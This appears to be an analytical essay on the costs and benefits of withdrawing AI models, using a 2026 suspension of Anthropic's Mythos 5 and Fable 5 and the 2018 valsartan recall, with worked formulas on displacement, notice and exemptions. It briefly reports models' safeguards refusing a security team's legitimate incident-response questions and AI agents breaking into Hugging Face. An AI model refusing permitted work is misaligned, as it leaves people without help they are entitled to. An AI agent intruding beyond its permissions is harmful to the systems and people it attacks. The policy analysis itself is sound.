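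On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Everyone else stayed barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

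Foreign users, including organisations the administration had already cleared, had no date for regaining access. Herrera and Nolan reported that many of the 111 organisations on the administration's approved list for Mythos were overseas. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its remaining partners.

Refunds returned some subscription fees but did not pay for lost work. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Anthropic's ordinary terms already let customers in the UK and the European Economic Area ask for a refund within 14 days of buying.

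Fable 5 came back on 1 July with tighter conditions for subscribers. They could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that, they had to buy credits to use it. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that this gave them fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered. After complaints, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

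A model that companies had used for a year would have been much harder to remove because, according to Stamos, most companies have no system that switches automatically to another provider. Those that can switch have usually not adapted their prompts to the second model or tested them on it. After a switch, their products might keep running but give worse answers, which can be harder to notice than an outage.

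### When stopping a drug is more dangerous than taking it

Drug recalls offer better evidence of how a sudden withdrawal affects people, because researchers can follow patients through their medical records. The July 2018 recall of contaminated valsartan is the best-studied case.

Cynthia Jackevicius and colleagues studied 55,461 Canadian patients aged 65 or over who had received one of the recalled valsartan products. Healio's *ED visits spike, prescribing patterns change in wake of valsartan recall* (2019) reports that most had switched within a month, 74% of them to a related drug and 9% to valsartan from another source. But after three months, 10.7% had not filled a prescription for any alternative. Emergency visits for high blood pressure rose from 0.11% of patients a month to 0.17%, about 33 extra visits a month in a group that size.

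The researchers could not tell how many of those visits were medical emergencies. Some patients may only have wanted a new prescription, and hospital admissions for high blood pressure did not rise. In their report, quoted by Global News, the researchers suggested that frightening news coverage may also have led some people to stop treatment to avoid a possible carcinogen.

A larger American study suggests more serious harm. *A Retrospective Cohort Study of the 2018 Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Recalls* (Devine, Tadrous and colleagues, 2024) compared 76,934 people who were taking valsartan on the recall date with 509,472 similar patients on drugs that stayed on sale. Over the next six months, the valsartan group had a 22% higher rate of hospital and urgent care for heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and high blood pressure. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the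 groups may explain part of the gap.

At the FDA's worst-case estimate of one extra cancer per 8,000 people, 55,461 patients would have about seven extra cancers over their lifetimes, and a recall could prevent only those caused by future tablets. A cancer is far worse than a trip to an emergency department, so the recall may still have been right, but the disruption from a recall can be large enough to affect the decision.

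Germany seems to have avoided most of the problem. Patients there moved mainly from valsartan to candesartan, and national figures showed no sign of under-treatment, according to *Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany*. Candesartan was already the country's most prescribed drug of this kind, so doctors knew it well.

American patients on valsartan mostly switched to losartan, which also had a nitrosamine impurity, NMBA. If the FDA had strictly enforced its NMBA limit of 0.96 ppm, it would have taken much of the losartan off the market while valsartan was already in short supply.

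On 20 March 2019 the agency announced that it would not object if certain makers temporarily sold losartan with up to 9.82 ppm, about ten times the limit. It expected many companies to have clean losartan ready in about six months. Its scientists judged that six months at the higher level would make no meaningful difference to cancer risk, compared with a lifetime at the normal limit. The arithmetic supports them. In total exposure, six months at the higher level is equivalent to about five years at the limit:

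(9.82 ÷ 0.96) × 0.5 years ≈ 5.1 years

The limit allows an added risk of 1 in 100,000 over 70 years, so 5.1 years' worth of exposure at that level adds a risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. But untreated high blood pressure raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In *FDA Statement on the agency's list of known nitrosamine-free valsartan*, FDA Commissioner Gottlieb wrote that the danger of stopping the drug abruptly "far outweighs" the danger of the impurity. The FDA repeatedly told patients to keep taking even recalled tablets until a pharmacist or doctor had replaced them.

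Under the exception, makers still had to recall losartan above 9.82 ppm, and the FDA decided case by case whether to release batches between the two figures. It also published a list of 40 related products that it had assessed as containing no known nitrosamines. But the exception seems to have lasted longer than estimated. On 20 September 2019, six months after the announcement, Torrent was still recalling only batches above 9.82 ppm. A regulator that temporarily tolerates a flaw should set an end date and require a new decision to extend it.

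The same reasoning fits AI flaws that cause accidents at a steady rate. If an agent occasionally deletes the wrong file, using it for a few more weeks adds a small, predictable amount of damage, and customers can keep working while they arrange a replacement. The reasoning fits jailbreaks less well, because they harm people other than the customer and one successful cyberattack can do all its damage in an afternoon, whereas cancer risk builds up slowly with each dose.

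### How much harm a withdrawal avoids

When a regulator withdraws one model, some of the people misusing it move to another. This displacement can cancel most of the benefit. A simple formula gives the harm that a withdrawal avoids:

Harm avoided = A × (h₁ − s × h₂)

A is the number of harmful attempts on the withdrawn model, and h₁ is the expected harm from each one. The share of attempts that move to a substitute is s, and h₂ is the expected harm from each attempt there.

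Suppose that attackers make 200 attempts a day on a model, and that each has a 1% chance of doing $100,000 of damage. The expected harm per attempt, h₁, is then $1,000. Suppose also that 90% of the attempts move to a substitute after the withdrawal. If the substitute has the same flaw, h₂ is also $1,000:

200 × ($1,000 − 0.9 × $1,000) = $20,000 a day

If the substitute is much safer and h₂ is only $100:

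200 × ($1,000 − 0.9 × $100) = $182,000 a day

Withdrawing the model harms legitimate users every day that the withdrawal lasts. If 100,000 people use the model for ordinary work, and the substitute costs each of them an average of $1 a day in extra time or worse results, the total cost is $100,000 a day.

| Substitute | h₂ | Harm avoided per day | Cost to users per day | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
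| Much safer | $100 | $182,000 | $100,000 | $82,000 |
| Same flaw | $1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
| Somewhat worse | $1,200 | −$16,000 | $100,000 | −$116,000 |

In the last row, withdrawal increases the harm from attacks, even before counting the harm to users who depend on the model. This happens whenever s × h₂ is greater than h₁.

Users also pay a one-time cost to switch, because they must rewrite prompts and check that their software still works. At $10 per user, that adds $1 million. Even with the much safer substitute, the withdrawal would need to last just over 12 days to recover that cost. If the danger is spread evenly over time, a very short suspension may therefore cost more than it saves. It makes more sense if an attack is likely within days.

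The formula is easy to misuse because the attackers who move may differ from those who give up. Suppose that skilled attackers make 20 of the 200 daily attempts and do 90% of the damage, or $9,000 per attempt. They all move to a model with the same flaw, while the amateurs give up. Then s is 10%, and a regulator who set h₂ to the average of $1,000 would expect the withdrawal to avoid $180,000 of harm a day. But h₂ should be $9,000, the harm per attempt by those who moved, so the withdrawal avoids $20,000 a day.

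Nobody has published values for Fable 5, but the main disagreement is about h₁ and h₂. If Anthropic's tests were right, h₁ and h₂ were about equal for the tasks in Amazon's report, since Anthropic's own products sent people to Opus 4.8. The withdrawal would then have avoided almost no harm. If the bypass gave access to everything Mythos could do, as the government feared, h₁ was much larger than h₂ and the withdrawal could have had a large benefit. Either way, A was probably small at first, because few people were known to have the technique.

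A recall that pushes users to other models can also make attackers harder to catch. Anthropic kept prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect abuse, whereas GitHub's other Claude models had no data retention. A malicious Copilot user who switched to Opus 4.8 therefore left less evidence, and one who moved to an open-weight model on a private server left Anthropic none.

Legitimate customers may also switch to other models and not return. In a letter of 3 August, five senators warned that unpredictable cut-offs encourage companies to adopt Chinese models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices reflect investors' hopes and Chinese developers had news of their own. Z.ai, for example, released a strong open-weight model, GLM 5.2, four days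 after the order. The senators' concern is still reasonable, because a business that has rebuilt its software around another model has little reason to pay to switch back.

### Notice, and when it helps attackers

Companies often retire models without much trouble, largely because customers know in advance. On 31 July 2026 GitHub announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, and suggested a replacement for each. It let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier that year GitHub gave 36 days' notice before removing Claude Sonnet 4.

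A month's notice does no harm if the old model is safe, but each day of notice prolongs the harm if it is dangerous. In the example with the much safer substitute, if a week's notice cut the one-off cost of switching from $1 million to $200,000, waiting would save $800,000 and give up $574,000 in net benefit over the seven days, so the notice would be worth giving.

The answer changes if the announcement also alerts attackers. Suppose it triples their attempts to 600 a day while the model is still online. Attackers would then do $600,000 of damage a day, compared with $18,000 after an immediate withdrawal. Even after subtracting the $100,000 a day that users save by keeping the model, a week's notice would cost almost $3.4 million more than immediate withdrawal.

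Advance notice of a recall is most dangerous when few people know of the flaw and the announcement hints at where to find it. A criminal with a week's access to a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can also collect them and exploit them after the model is withdrawn. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download a copy before the deadline and keep it.

Announcing a recall date publicly is much safer when the flaw causes accidents than when people can exploit it, because users have no reason to trigger an accident before the deadline. An announcement also does less damage when a jailbreak is already on public forums, though the deadline may still attract people who had not tried it.

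If a jailbreak is serious and still secret, a regulator could give the developer and the cloud companies a few hours' notice to prepare a substitute, without describing the flaw to customers. A longer or wider private warning would help more users but would probably leak. When the model is shut off, customers should learn what is no longer available, what still works and when to expect further news. In June, Anthropic, Amazon and GitHub told customers the first two but could not give a date, because the government had not set conditions for ending the order.

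### Keeping essential users online

A regulator can greatly reduce the cost to users by exempting the few who would suffer most. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 users are hospitals, utilities and similar organisations, that they bear $60,000 of the $100,000 daily cost, and that 1% of harmful attempts come from their accounts. With the much safer substitute, exempting them saves $60,000 a day and allows about $1,800 of harm that the recall would have prevented. This result depends on the 1% figure, so the regulator has to know who these users are and how well they protect their accounts.

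The Mythos 5 exemption was sensible, but it took two weeks, and outsiders could not see how Commerce had chosen the organisations. Much of the delay was avoidable. Organisations that need uninterrupted access could register before any emergency, prove who they are and accept closer monitoring. The regulator could publish the types of organisation that qualify. It could set the rules for trusted foreign partners at the same time, because a hospital in an allied country needs to defend its computers as much as an American one does.

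Exemptions for these users also need to cover which requests the model will answer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the leading American ones refused too many of its requests, according to the senators. Hugging Face still had access to American models, but their safeguards treated its security team's detailed questions about the attack like an attacker's.

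### Choosing a substitute and shutting down in stages

A replacement model helps customers only if it works for their task and lacks the flaw. The FDA checked products for nitrosamines before listing them as clean, and a regulator should likewise test a replacement model before recommending it. Customers also need permission to use it. Administrators of large Copilot accounts may have to enable a replacement before their staff can select it, and an administrator who learns of a withdrawal on a Friday night may not enable one until Monday.

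Automatically switching users to a replacement model is convenient in a chat window if they can see which model is answering. It is riskier in a product that gives medical or legal advice, because the replacement might make mistakes that the product's designers never checked for. An error message may be safer there. Developers should let business customers choose in advance between an error message and a replacement, and show them which requests went to the replacement.

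A developer can withdraw a model in stages by blocking the dangerous kind of request at once, refusing new customers from the same day and giving existing customers a few weeks to move their ordinary work. During those weeks, it can switch the old model off for an hour at a time so that customers discover which of their systems still depend on it. Commerce's order did not allow for stages, because it applied to people based on their nationality, not on what they asked the model to do.

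### Contracts and backup plans

Customers cannot rely on their contracts for protection. Standard service agreements promise a certain level of availability but rarely cover government-ordered suspensions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Forrester's *Total Recall* advised American companies that a model's availability no longer depends only on these agreements. A business with enough bargaining power could still ask for a named fallback model, immediate notice of any government order that affects its service and a refund for the days without service. It is unlikely to get compensation for lost business, since no developer would want to insure its customers against government orders.

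A working backup helps users more than a refund does. On 16 July 2026 Fable 5 had a fault that lasted about four and a half hours, and at its worst almost 31% of Copilot's requests to the model failed. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), users could avoid the problem by selecting another model or letting Copilot choose one. They could do this because Copilot already offered several models in one menu. A company that has built its software around a single model has to set up its own way to switch to another.

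The right backup depends on which kind of withdrawal a company wants to prepare for. Another model from the same developer was enough in June, but would be useless if an order covered everything that developer sells. A rival developer's model protects against that, but not against a recall of every model with the same flaw. An open-weight model on the company's own computers would remain usable under almost any order. If people's safety depends on a service, the last resort should be a procedure that staff can follow without AI.

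Whichever backup a company chooses, it should run real work through it several times a year and compare the results. Regulators could require this of hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI for essential work. They already have a reason to want these tests, because the lack of tested backups among essential users is one of the main sources of harm when a model is withdrawn.
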